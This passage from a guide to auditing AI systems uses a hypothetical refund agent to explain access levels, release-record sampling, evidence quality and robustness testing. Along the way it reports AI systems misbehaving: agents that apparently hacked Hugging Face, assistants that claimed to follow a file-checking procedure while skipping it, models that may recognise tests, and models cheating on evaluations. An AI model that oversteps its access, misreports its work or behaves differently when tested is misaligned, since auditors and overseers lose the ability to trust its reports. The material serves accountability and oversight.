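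Access in 2026 has been uneven. METR's pilot included the chains of thought of unreleased models, which evaluators had rarely seen before. Access was much more restricted when three researchers investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. The investigation covered a single incident, so it is only roughly comparable to an audit, but it fell short even of AAL-1 in duration and ability to query.

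Brundage and colleagues designed the levels for companies that develop models, so the refund company cannot simply adopt them. They add that an audit of a business that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if an auditor has also examined that model. Still, readers of any audit report can use the table to ask whether the auditor would have noticed if the company had lied. At the refund company, the answer may depend on where the auditor got the list of releases.

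### Why companies limit access

Developers worry about losing trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator can use word probabilities to work out a model's size and design, and that leaked details of its safety filters would help attackers. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Preparing secure access takes time from staff who may already be busy with a release. The refund company has similar worries on a smaller scale, because its order records contain customers' addresses and its fraud rules would help anyone planning to cheat it.

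Some companies have also argued that deep access is unnecessary. Casper and colleagues cite Google's claim to EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways, such as testing inputs and outputs, to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated. It is reasonable for a measurement like the refund agent's error rate, which nobody could determine by reading the code. But it fails for a question such as whether customers can edit a note the agent relies on, which an auditor with the code might answer in minutes.

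The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, sees a useful but limited role for outsiders. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three purposes. In confirmation, assessors check the developer's own tests and reasoning, for example by rerunning the refund company's 500 cases. In what the Forum calls robustness assessment, they use different methods from the developer's, such as new misleading requests. In supplementation, they provide expertise the developer lacks. For example, a fraud investigator might help write better test cases.

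The Forum holds that outside assessments complement internal safety work but do not replace it. It also wants assessors to get "only the minimum information necessary", and only after they prove that they can protect it. This is sensible security practice, but it leaves open who decides what is necessary. If the developer decides, an auditor may never learn that a relevant document exists. The Forum's members are the companies that would open their files, so they have an obvious interest in interpreting "necessary" narrowly.

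### Secure ways to give access

Most of these worries concern how the auditor gets access, and other industries have dealt with similar ones. The simplest arrangement is for the auditor to examine sensitive material at the company, on the company's machines, so that nothing leaves the building. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear facilities. The Illinois Act lets developers insist on this arrangement for documents. On-site review is slow and expensive, though, and the company can watch which files the auditor opens.

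Auditors can also get quite deep access remotely. In what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, the auditor sends an analysis program to the company's servers, which run it on the model and return the results. The auditor never gets a copy of the weights. Some results would reveal enough to reconstruct parts of the model, so the company needs a way to object to particular requests, and someone has to settle any disputes.

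A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that can run a test without showing the model to the auditor or the test questions to the company. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried enclaves with software from OpenMined, a non-profit, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Hiding the questions matters as much as hiding the model, because engineers could tune the agent to questions they had read, as with the 500 cases.

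Legal and administrative safeguards are more conventional. Auditors can sign confidentiality agreements that make them liable for leaks, use accounts that expire automatically, and see only the files their part of the work requires. Casper and colleagues argue that such measures can reduce the risk to roughly the level that employees already pose. Employees may even pose a greater risk, since AI companies regularly hire researchers from their competitors.

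When a report is redacted for confidentiality, readers cannot tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a bad result. The Hugging Face investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), partly address this in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by stating that they point out every OpenAI redaction that was important to their conclusions. Readers still have to trust the investigators, but not OpenAI's choice of redactions. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, goes further by asking that evaluators who work inside AI companies keep full editorial control and disclose what kind of access they had.

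A company may still refuse to show something. If it does so without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can. If the refund company will not let anyone test the email service, the auditor should not assume that email works as well as chat. At a minimum, the report should state the refusal next to the conclusion it affects.

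### Confirming the version in use

An auditor who has tested one version of the agent still has to show that customers use that version. Brundage and colleagues expect this check from AAL-2 upwards.

If the company holds all the files, the auditor can compare the tested files with the live ones using a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file is altered. The auditor calculates the hash of the tested package, including the model, instructions and filters, and then watches an engineer do the same on the live servers. If the codes match, the files are almost certainly identical. The hash does not cover anything outside the package, such as a rule that sends some customers to another version, so the auditor also needs to read the deployment settings.

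A company that rents its model cannot hash the weights, and the vendor may change the model without telling anyone. Brundage and colleagues report that some providers have substituted weaker or compressed models when their systems were overloaded. Without a hash, the auditor can compare behaviour. A language model's answers can vary from run to run, so suppose the auditor sends the same 500 requests to the tested version twice and its decisions differ on 3% of them. The auditor then sends the requests to the live service. If the live service's decisions differ from the tested version's on 11%, customers are almost certainly using something else. A figure near 3% supports a match, but the auditor could still miss a new weakness to one rare kind of forged message.

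The company should not be able to recognise the auditor's live requests, or it could direct them to a more careful version of the agent. The auditor can send the requests from ordinary customer accounts, with permission from a senior manager who keeps the details from the engineers, and can return any money the agent pays.

A dishonest company could also give the auditor a response that the model produced for a different request. Goyal and colleagues simulated this trick with 1,500 small classifiers. A probe given only the final predictions did no better than guessing, but it improved as it was given more of the internal calculations. This shows that internal access can help expose a substitution, but the classifiers were far simpler than a refund agent, so the experiment doesn't show how reliably it would do so here.

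Even a confirmed match may not last. At 180 changes a year, the company would release about seven new versions during a two-week test. It can freeze the agent during the test, but will resume making changes afterwards. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certification state the conditions it depends on, and that it lapse or return for review when one of them changes materially. The refund auditor could write that the conclusion covers a named version with its current instructions and a $200 payment limit, and that it lapses if the company replaces the model, connects a new tool or raises the limit.

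## Checking that the process was followed

The refund company states that every change to its agent passed a fixed 500-case test before release. To check this, the auditor breaks the statement into separate requirements, identifies the control meant to ensure each requirement is met, and judges whether that control is well designed. The auditor then follows one change from start to finish, samples others, interviews staff, and checks what people claim against records made at the time.

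### Requirements, controls and design

The company's sentence contains at least five requirements, and each can fail on its own.

| Words | Requirement | Control | A failure the release records might not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| "every change" | No new version reaches customers outside the release procedure | Only the deployment software can alter the live agent | An employee edits the agent's instructions in an admin panel, and nobody counts the edit among the 180 changes |
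| "passes" | The score reaches a mark set beforehand | The gate compares the score with a stored mark | Someone lowers the mark for a difficult release |
| "fixed" | The cases and their correct answers stay the same | Edits to the case file need approval | An engineer deletes cases that the agent keeps failing |
| "500-case" | The run covers every case | The gate counts the results | The run stops after 320 cases, and the software reports the percentage for those |
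| "before release" | The released version is the one that passed | The gate ties each result to a version | An engineer edits the agent between the test and the release |

A requirement with no control to enforce it is an audit finding, even if the requirement was met. For example, if nothing protects the case file, the cases may have stayed the same all year, but only because nobody happened to change them.

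To judge a control's design, the auditor assumes that everyone follows it exactly and asks whether that would meet the requirement. A gate that lets the release manager override a failing score without giving a reason is badly designed, even if the manager has never done so. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish this design effectiveness from operating effectiveness, which is whether the control works in practice. Auditors check design first because there is little point in sampling records of a control that could not have worked. Finding a weak design also helps them decide what to check later. In this example, they would search the gate's log for overrides.

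### Following one change

The auditor next picks one change and follows it through every step. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes such a walkthrough as physically observing and tracing a workflow, noting each step and who is responsible for it.

Suppose the auditor chooses release 112, which reworded the agent's instructions about late parcels. The test ended at 14:40 with a passing score, the release manager approved the version at 15:05, and the deployment software installed it at 15:20. But the history of the instructions file shows an edit at 14:55, after the test had ended. Customers therefore got a version that nobody had tested, even though the test record and the approval are both genuine.

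An auditor cannot tell from one case how often this happens, but can tell which systems keep records, which of them staff can edit, and what to compare in every other case. An auditor who stopped here would have roughly the evidence for a SOC 2 Type 1 report, but not for a Type 2.

### Sampling the 180 changes

The auditor should sample from the list of releases and look for a test record for each one. Sampling from the test records would not reveal untested releases, because an untested release has no test record. Checking test records against the list of releases can instead find records that match no release, which may belong to abandoned versions or be fabricated.

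Suppose the auditor draws 59 of the 180 changes at random and finds that all 59 were tested. If the population were very large and 5% of it were untested, the chance of drawing 59 tested changes in a row would be

> 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05.

If a sample of 59 contains no deviations, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the deviation rate is below 5%. The refund company made only 180 changes, so the auditor has examined almost a third of them and can conclude slightly more. If eight changes were untested, a random sample of 59 would miss all of them about 3.9% of the time. If seven were untested, it would miss them all about 5.8% of the time. The auditor can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that at most seven changes were untested.

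One deviation in the sample weakens the result considerably, raising the upper bound for a very large population from 5% to about 7.8%. For this population of 180, the auditor can rule out only more than 12 untested changes.

These figures hold only if every change had the same chance of selection. Suppose 12 changes were untested. A random sample of 59 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time, but a release manager who picked the 59 could easily avoid them all. The first 59 changes of the year would also be a poor sample, because they all date from before May and miss the holiday season. The auditor should generate the random numbers and keep them, so that a reviewer can repeat the draw.

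The rate also gives every change equal weight, although correcting a spelling mistake matters much less than raising a payment limit from $200 to $2,000. One untested release is only 0.6% of the year's changes, but if it stayed live for six weeks, it handled customers for about 12% of the year. A random sample of 59 changes has a 67% chance of missing any particular release. The auditor should therefore examine every change that affected the agent's powers and sample the rest.

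The cause of a deviation also matters. If a server failed and lost one test result, the sample is still representative of the other releases. If the manager switched the gate off to meet a deadline, the auditor has learned that one person can disable the control, and the low deviation rate is much less reassuring. Such a deviation can justify an adverse finding even when the other 58 changes had none.

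If the records are machine-readable, software can match all 180 releases to the test log in minutes, so auditors do not need to estimate how many lack a passing result. Sampling is still useful for slower work, such as reading the raw answers, questioning the approver, or rerunning the 500 cases on a stored version to see whether the recorded score was plausible. These checks do not measure how often the agent pays customers who lie, which needs a separate test with its own statistics.

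### Interviews

Interviews help an auditor find the informal ways staff get around a procedure. Asking staff to show the last urgent fix they released gives the auditor a date and a version to look up. This is more useful than asking whether they test every change, because they are likely to just say yes. The auditor should ask the release manager, an engineer and someone on the night shift the same questions, because a disagreement between them shows where to look further.

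Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may withhold or alter what they tell reviewers because they fear retaliation, expect that nothing will change, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Staff who would all gain from a release may also keep quiet together. Remedies include private interviews, anonymous reporting, whistleblower protection, and a clear statement from management about what employees may disclose. These help, but in a team of four a manager can often guess who talked. It is safer for everyone if the auditor uses the interview as a lead and bases the finding on a record. However, Homewood and colleagues also cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they never reported to senior management.

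### Ranking the evidence

Evidence is stronger when it dates from the event itself and when the people under audit had less chance to shape it. For the claim that release 112 passed its test, the ranking runs from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|
| The release manager says it passed | Poor memory, or loyalty to the company |
| The manager signs a statement that it passed | The same, though a signature makes the manager more accountable |
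| Staff prepare a summary of test results for the auditor | Omitted failures or copying errors |
| An engineer sent an email that day reporting the pass | The engineer may have misread the result |
| The company exports the test log and sends it | Someone may have filtered or edited the export |
| The auditor extracts the log from the test system | An administrator may have altered it earlier, or the system may have recorded the wrong thing |

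Homewood and colleagues sort evidence differently, into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements, describe how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources include process documents and approval emails, operational sources include staff interviews and walkthroughs, and technical sources include system logs and the reviewer's own tests. The tiers describe how close a source is to the daily work and the AI, which isn't the same as how far to trust it. A staff interview, for example, is an operational source, but it still depends on the staff member giving an accurate account.

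Auditors sometimes have to settle for weaker evidence. Gomez and colleagues describe METR's review of a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its models. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions rather than directly inspecting the sensitive material behind them, and rated where the evidence was strong or limited. These ratings let readers see which conclusions depend on the company's word.

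### Backdated, copied and generated records

A false record is hard to detect on its own, but it often conflicts with systems that its writer did not control.

Someone who writes a test record in November and dates it June has to make many details fit the earlier date. The record may name a model that the vendor released in August, or carry the approval of a manager who was on leave in June. Its file may have been created the week before the audit, along with 40 others. Each of these can have an innocent cause. Moving old records to new software, for instance, can give them all the same creation date, so the auditor should ask for an explanation before drawing a conclusion.

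An auditor can sometimes detect copied test records because they are too similar. A language model's answers vary between runs, so the auditor would expect the score, the duration and the list of failed cases to vary too. If each run had a 20% chance of repeating the previous score, ten repeats in a row would happen about once in ten million. But a company can configure its test so that an unchanged agent gives identical answers, and the auditor has to rule that out before concluding that the records were copied.

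Generated records are the hardest to recognise by reading, because a language model can easily vary the scores and wording of 180 test reports. Looking for the traces that a real test leaves elsewhere works better. If the company rents its model, 180 runs of 500 cases would send at least 90,000 requests to the vendor. If the vendor's usage records for the test account show only 60,000, about 60 runs are missing. The auditor should get these records directly from the vendor.

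None of these checks will reliably catch a company that controls every relevant system and plans the deception carefully. Catching one would take an audit at AAL-4, the highest assurance level Brundage and colleagues proposed. An ordinary process check can make forgery difficult and risky, but relying on a clean result still requires some trust in the company.

### Compliance reviews of frontier safety frameworks

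Companies that develop the most capable models make promises that are harder to check than "every change passes the test". By May 2025, 12 companies had published frontier AI frameworks, and two, Anthropic and the Emirati technology company G42, had committed to commissioning outside reviews of their compliance. Homewood and colleagues describe how such a review could work and distinguish it from an adequacy review, an assessment of whether the framework would reduce the risks enough if the company followed it.

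They pose six design questions and suggest three versions of the answers:

| Question | Options | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | Accounting, AI evaluation, consulting, AI audit, security audit or law firms, or a combination | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
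| Which evidence? | Structural, procedural, operational, technical | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four |
| How to assess? | The framework as written, a set of controls, or a scale of process maturity | As written | A light set of controls | A detailed set of controls |
| What to disclose? | Nothing, the fact of the review, a summary, or a detailed report | The fact of the review | The overall result publicly and a summary privately | A summary publicly and detailed results privately |
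| What follows a breach? | No delay, or a delay to some releases or other work until key areas or all areas comply | No delay | Delay until a few key areas comply | Delay until key areas comply |
| When? | Whenever the company chooses, at fixed intervals, or after set events | Whenever it chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The Big Four (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) appear in every version because Homewood and colleagues rate them highly for experience with compliance reviews and sensitive information, though low on AI expertise. Evaluation firms such as METR have that expertise but had never done a compliance review when the paper appeared. A team combining the two kinds of firm would have both strengths, but it costs more to organise, and it can become unclear who is responsible for a mistake.

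The choices also depend on one another. An evaluation firm adds little if the company shows it only organisation charts and board minutes, and those documents are usually too general for checking individual controls.

The minimalist version provides very little evidence of compliance. At the refund company, the auditor would read the release policy and collect a signed statement from the manager, without opening any of the 180 test records. The company could choose the date and announce only that a review had taken place. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that structural sources give limited assurance, and they offer the minimalist version as a feasible start for a first review. It would fall short of the yearly audit in the Illinois Act.

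The more ambitious version of the review is much more useful because it adds procedures and interviews, but it leaves out the system logs, which are the best evidence of what happened before a release. A company worried about security could let the reviewer extract a few selected logs on its premises, which would probably improve the review more than another round of interviews.

All three versions leave out reviews triggered by events such as a planned model release. Homewood and colleagues note that employees may behave better around an expected review. With a yearly review, that improvement may come at a quiet time, whereas a review tied to a release would encourage care when it matters most. But it could also delay the release, so companies are likely to resist it.

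### When the wording is too vague to breach

Suppose the refund company's policy said only that "significant changes receive appropriate testing". If 12 of the 180 changes went live untested, the company could call all 12 insignificant, and the auditor would have no deviation to report.

Frontier frameworks contain similar wording. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, a clause the company would satisfy whether or not it asked anyone. They suggest replacing such clauses with if-then commitments that state when the company must consult an expert.

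Until the company rewrites the framework, a reviewer can make a vague commitment testable by turning it into an objective and then into controls. Homewood and colleagues use the example of keeping a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, accurate after the model's release. Their sample controls include two named people who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of threats, and a meeting about the safety case after each release. A reviewer can check each control with a yes or no. A reviewer could instead use a process maturity scale, which grades how well developed a process is, often from one to five. But the company would then have to define several levels, when a compliance review needs only the one that counts as compliant.

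A company that writes its own controls has a reason to choose easy ones. It could reduce a promise of "appropriate testing" to "an engineer tries the agent once". The auditor should ask whether a company that met every control would have kept the original promise in any reasonable sense. If not, meeting every control does not justify a finding of compliance. To stay independent, the auditor should let the company propose the controls before fieldwork starts, then accept or reject them and publish the agreed list with the report.

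Sometimes internal documents settle the meaning. If a memo from January defines "significant" as any change to the agent's instructions, tools or payment limit, the auditor can hold the company to that definition. A definition that the company wrote after learning about the 12 untested changes deserves much less weight. If no usable definition exists, the auditor should report that compliance with the commitment could not be determined, and quote the wording so that readers can see why. "No deviations found" would also be true, but reporting it would reward the company for making a commitment too vague to violate.

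### What internal auditors can supply

An internal audit team can make an external auditor's work faster and better. Its staff report to the board, know the systems and have access, at least in principle, to any information they need. Gomez and colleagues propose that AI developers use such teams to examine three layers: the models, the technical systems around them, and the governance that decides on releases. They cite the credit bureau Equifax to show why examining one layer is not enough. Before its 2017 data breach, Equifax had documented its risks and procedures but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

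Several of the tests they suggest would also suit an outside auditor. The auditor could look for an occasion when the safety framework led to a release being stopped or changed. If there is none, the models may all have been safe, or nobody may be applying the framework. The auditor could also compare board minutes with release dates to see whether a model was released while a documented safety concern was unresolved, and search the code history for changes that nobody authorised or documented.

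An outside auditor can usually rely on internal auditors for a map of the systems, a list of controls, and a history of past problems and repairs. These save time, and the outside auditor will notice many errors in them while working. Internal auditors can also keep monitoring after the outside auditor leaves. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks and automated checks that run continuously.

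Internal auditors' conclusions need separate scrutiny because these auditors still work for the company. Their independence can also fail in less visible ways, for example if an engineer joins the audit team and then inspects a release gate they designed. The external auditor should check whom the internal auditors report to, where they worked before, and whether management has ever softened their findings.

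The outside auditor must also get the list of releases directly, draw a fresh sample, examine the most serious changes and form its own view on vague wording. It should then redo part of the internal work. Suppose internal auditors examined 60 releases and wrongly passed six. An outside auditor who rechecks ten of the 60 at random has about a 68% chance of finding at least one error. Finding even one would be a good reason to recheck many more.

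The Frontier Model Forum lists ways to confirm a developer's own assessment, and replication is the most important of these for process checks. This is because a methodology review can show that the internal auditors planned a sensible sample, but not that the records they read were genuine.

### Software that looks for missing evidence

Many compliance officers collect evidence with questionnaires, and software can now analyse the answers. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks for 20 types of gap in how organisations meet the EU AI Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness, logging and human oversight. Fixed rules search the answers for signs of a gap, such as "no automated monitoring". The tool treats positive answers as doubtful if they contain phrases such as "roadmap" or "partially". A language model handles unclear answers and compares answers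 with one another, and a second agent then suggests repairs.

The researchers tested the tool on 41 questionnaire items about nine AI systems, in which two experts had identified 37 gaps. It found about 32 of the gaps (86%) and raised about eight false alarms, so 80% of its flags were correct. Its F1 score, which combines those two rates, was 0.83, compared with 0.53 for GPT-4o given a few examples. The test was small, and the researchers did not formally measure how well the two experts agreed. Still, the tool could save an auditor time at the start of an engagement. If the refund company's answers never mentioned attacks on the agent, the tool would probably flag the lack of adversarial testing.

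The published method can't verify a company's answers, because none of its steps compares them with logs or with the system itself. For example, it checks whether the stated log retention period meets the Act's six-month minimum, so a company that writes "12 months" but deletes its logs after 30 days would pass that check.

In its final comparison, the tool drops a flagged gap if another answer clearly confirms that the missing capability exists. This step reduced false positives from 69% to 12% in preliminary tests, which is useful when people answer honestly, but one invented sentence about monitoring might remove an accurate flag elsewhere in the questionnaire. A company could also run the tool before the audit and rewrite its answers until the flags disappear. Driouich and colleagues warn of over-reliance and false assurance, and want qualified people to review the output.

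### AI agents that do audit work

An auditor might also ask an AI agent to open the 59 sampled records one by one and report any problems. The agent may reply that it has read every record, but the auditor needs to know what it actually did. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compares what AI assistants said about their methods with logs of the tools they used. The study covers 2,031 sessions and eight models, mainly six well-known ones from 2024 and 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o.

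In the first experiment, the models worked on sets of 50 files and could either open each file separately or process many with a single command. Under the default prompt, none of the six models opened the files individually in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions but never followed it. However, the paper gives the default prompt as "check these files", so it is unclear how plainly the models had been told to avoid the shortcut. When the prompt explicitly told them not to read the files in a batch, four of the six complied 90% to 100% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B complied 10% of the time, and GPT-4o never did.

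Compliance also varied with the task. The models recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time when asked to keep an audit trail, but they found and masked personal data before analysing a file only 4% of the time when instructed to. Shin attributes the difference to training that rewards the text a model writes but not the steps it takes. The results fit that explanation, but the experiments did not test it by varying the training reward. Auditors should note that, whatever the cause, an agent may write excellent reasons for its decisions and still skip a step that leaves no trace in the text.

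The shortcuts were fairly easy to prevent. Removing the batch tools raised compliance from zero to about 75% on average, and a single mid-session correction fixed the problem in all 30 default sessions where Shin tried it.

Detecting the shortcuts from the text alone was much harder. Nine people without relevant expertise read the output of 29 sessions, and their majority verdict recognised none of the 15 in which the model had followed the procedure. Because this result covers only honest work, it does not show how often a false claim would fool them. AI judges did better, at 60% at best, while automatic scoring of the logs reached at least 95%. Shin also offers a proof that no reader of the text could reliably detect skipped steps, but it assumes that the text contains no trace of them. In a real audit, a skipped file may contain an error, and a careful reader may notice that the report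 does not mention it.

The models are too old for these rates to predict how an agent would behave in December 2026, but the precautions take little effort and don't depend on the exact rates. The auditor can give the agent only the tools it needs, keep the log of its actions, and check that it opened all 59 records. The files in Shin's benchmark also contained hidden errors, and an auditor can do the same by adding five invented records of untested changes. If the agent misses two of them, it has not read the records carefully enough, even if it reports otherwise.

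The refund company needs the same precautions if an AI agent runs its release test. The agent's message that "all 500 cases passed" ranks near the bottom as evidence, alongside the manager's word, until somebody checks it against the log.

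## Testing robustness independently

To measure how often the refund agent pays customers who lie, the auditor has to test it, in eight steps:

1. State the claim precisely enough for a test to refute it.
2. Fix the acceptance criterion.
3. Choose the conditions.
4. Build fresh cases.
5. Run them on the whole system.
6. Grade the outcomes.
7. Calculate the uncertainty.
8. Record what nobody tested.

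The auditor should finish the first four steps before sending any requests, because someone who sets the pass mark after seeing the results can choose one that gives the answer they want. The refund company's full robustness claim, with its 1% limit and three kinds of deception, is already precise enough.

### How many wrong payments to allow

A pass mark of ten wrong payments in 1,000 requests, as in the earlier example, gives the company the benefit of the doubt. An agent with a true rate of 1.2% would still pass about a third of the time. A stricter auditor puts the burden of proof on the company, and accepts the claim only if an agent with a true rate of 1% would have at most a 5% chance of doing so well. This is the same 95% confidence as in the sampling of release records. If the agent makes no wrong payments in *n* random requests, the test has to satisfy

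> 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

and the smallest *n* that does so is 299. A test that tolerates a few wrong payments needs more requests.

| Misleading requests | Most wrong payments allowed | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% |
| 628 | 2 | 39% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 79% |

The 299-case test is the cheapest, but an agent with half the failure rate the company claims would usually fail it. A company that expects a true failure rate of about 0.5% would do better to pay for 2,000 cases.

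A company should not pay for several small tests and publish only the best one. If its system's true failure rate is just above 1%, and it commissions ten separate 299-case tests, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show no failures. The audit report therefore has to list every test that anyone started.

The company's file sets no limit on how many honest customers the agent may turn away, so the auditor should also agree on one, and perhaps on a limit for the size of a wrong payment. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats the severity of failures as a separate dimension from robustness. One wrong payment of $2,000 costs more than 20 wrong payments of $50, although it raises the error rate much less.

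### Choosing the conditions

Noisy or unusual inputs include spelling mistakes, clumsy translations, missing order numbers and blurred photos of damaged goods. The tester can take an ordinary request, change only its form and check whether the agent's decision changes. If it does, the agent is reacting to something that has no bearing on the refund. These tests take little effort because the right answer stays the same, and they can also show that the agent refuses honest customers who write badly.

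New users have different habits, speak different languages and lie in different ways. If the company starts selling in Brazil, a rate measured on last year's customers may no longer hold. Tests with requests typical of the new customers can show whether it does before the launch, although the company has to guess what those requests will look like.

When a component or supplier fails, the agent may be unable to check a customer's story. If the courier's tracking service stops responding, for example, a careful agent would wait or pass the request to an employee, but a careless one might believe the customer. To see what the agent does, the tester can use a test copy of the system and switch the tracking service off, slow it down or make it return an old delivery status. The company that supplies the language model may also replace it with a newer version. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*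 warns that greater capability does not automatically bring greater reliability, so the auditor should not assume that an upgrade made the agent harder to cheat.

A deliberate attacker adapts to what the agent does. Testers imitate this by playing customers who try to get money they aren't owed and change their approach after each refusal. This can uncover weaknesses that a fixed list of requests would miss, but it does not show how often ordinary liars succeed.

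Ordinary people may find problems that professional testers overlook. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that NIST's ARIA programme combines model tests and red teaming with field tests, in which people use a system in realistic situations. The refund auditor could pay 100 members of the public to ask for refunds, giving half of them an honest reason and letting the rest invent their own stories.

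The auditor should report results for each kind of condition separately. If the agent wrongly pays 21 of 500 misleading requests, its error rate is 4.2%. Adding 500 misspelled requests from honest customers would halve that rate to 2.1% without making the agent any better.

### Rerunning the company's cases or writing new ones

Rerunning the company's 500 cases mainly checks whether its reported results were right. New cases check whether those results say much about other requests.

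| Possible error | Would a rerun find it? | Would new cases find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff invented or miscounted the results | Usually, if the auditor has the version they tested | No |
| The live agent differs from the version that passed | Often, because the scores may differ | Not by themselves |
| The stored "correct" decision is wrong | Only if somebody also reads the cases | No, though new cases avoid the error |
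| Engineers tuned the agent to these 500 cases | No | Yes, if the new cases are of the same kinds |
| The 500 cases leave out a kind of deception | No, though reading them might | Yes, if the auditor thinks of it |
| The company's test setup omits a live component | No, if the auditor uses the same setup | Yes, if the auditor tests the whole system |

A rerun is quick and worth doing first. If the records show no wrong payments and the rerun produces nine, the auditor has to find out why before relying on any of the company's other results.

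New test cases take more care to write, because a bad result may be the fault of the cases rather than the agent. The company could object that nobody would send such strange requests. To address this objection in advance, the auditor can ask the company to comment on the planned kinds of deception and their proportions before the test, without showing it the requests. The set should include both new examples of the kinds the company already tests and kinds it has left out, so that the auditor can tell whether the agent has trouble with unfamiliar wording or with unfamiliar kinds of deception.

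### Building fresh cases

The 95% bounds hold only if the cases are a random sample of the requests that the claim covers. Cases taken from the company's fraud records don't meet this condition, because those records contain only the lies that somebody noticed. If a forged message worked and nobody found out, the company recorded the request as honest. The auditor can look for such cases by checking a few hundred randomly chosen paid refunds with the couriers and the staff who supposedly approved them.

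Each test case needs an order record and a correct decision, which the writer fixes in advance. A second person should then decide the case without seeing the writer's answer. If the two disagree, the refund policy may be unclear, and auditors would learn little about the agent from a wrong payment in that case.

The cases also have to differ from one another. Suppose a tester writes 50 stories and has a language model reword each one ten times. If the agent treats all versions of a story alike, the auditor learns hardly more from the 500 cases than from the original 50. If the agent makes no wrong payments in 50 independent cases, the auditor can conclude only that its rate of wrong payments is below about 6%, compared with 0.6% for 500 independent cases.

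Nobody who works on the agent should see the cases before the test. NIST applies the same principle in an evaluation programme it launched in August 2026, which tests models on hidden data in a closed environment (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). The programme starts with image analysis, so it won't supply refund requests.

A retest needs new cases, because the engineers will have seen the first 500. The auditor could write 1,000 at the start, use half in the first test, and keep the other half secret for the retest.

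### Testing the whole system

The tester should send requests the way customers do, and let the agent use its real instructions, filters and order data. Payments can go to test accounts. If an employee normally reviews refunds above $100, the test should include that employee, because they may catch some of the agent's mistakes or approve everything without reading it. The claim concerns the agent's payments, so the auditor should record both what the agent tried to pay and what the company would have lost.

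*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute (AISI), 2026) reports that some recent models often judge that they may be in a test. An agent may therefore behave differently in a test than in use. The auditor can make a test harder to recognise by using realistic order histories and sending requests from ordinary customer accounts, but can't be sure that the agent won't recognise it.

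### Grading the outcomes

Suppose the auditor sends 500 fresh misleading requests and an automated grader reports 21 wrong payments. Such a grader is often another language model that reads the conversation. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) notes that these graders have systematic biases, such as favouring longer or more confident answers. They can also miss a payment that the conversation doesn't mention. If the agent refuses a refund and then issues store credit for the same amount, a grader that reads only the messages would record a success. The payment log is a better source because it shows whether money moved.

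If the grader misses one wrong payment in five, the 21 it found are 80% of the total, so the true count is about 26. Agreement rates can hide this problem. A grader that finds 21 of 26 wrong payments and raises no false alarms still agrees with a perfect human grader on 495 of the 500 cases, or 99%. Arawjo warns researchers against running statistical tests on uncorrected grader scores, even when the grader and people agree closely.

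The method he recommends, prediction-powered inference, estimates the grader's error from a smaller sample that people have graded, then corrects the overall result. In a simple version, people check all 21 reported wrong payments and a random 100 of the 479 requests that the grader cleared. If they find one missed payment among the 100, the grader probably missed about five in all, which again gives a total of 26. But the number missed could plausibly be anything from one to about 24. For a test this small, people might as well grade all 500 requests, which would take about 17 hours at two minutes each.

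In larger tests, the auditor may have to accept missing some failures and say so. When AISI used an automated monitor to look for models cheating during evaluations, it checked the monitor against examples that people had found by hand. It described its counts as lower bounds because the monitor could still have missed some cases.

Missed failures are most dangerous when the grader reports no failures. If the grader catches only 80% of wrong payments, the auditor needs 373 clean cases instead of 299 to support the 1% claim with the same confidence.

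### Calculating the uncertainty

The agent made no wrong payments in the company's own 500 test cases. If those cases were a random sample of misleading requests, an auditor could be 95% confident that the agent pays wrongly on fewer than about 0.6% of such requests. But this bound applies only to requests like those in the company's set, and it is doubtful even for those if engineers have tuned the agent on them. If 200 of the 500 requests came from honest customers, only 300 could have produced a wrong payment, and the bound rises to about 1%.

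If an auditor found three wrong payments in 500 random cases, the observed error rate of 0.6% would be below the company's limit, but the upper bound on the true rate, about 1.5%, would be above it. The auditor should then report that the test neither proved nor refuted the company's claim.

The auditor's fresh cases leave much less doubt. If people confirm the 21 wrong payments and find no others, the error rate is 4.2%, with a 95% interval of about 2.6% to 6.4%. Even the lower end is well above 1%, so the claim fails. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would make 21 or more wrong payments less than once in ten million such tests.

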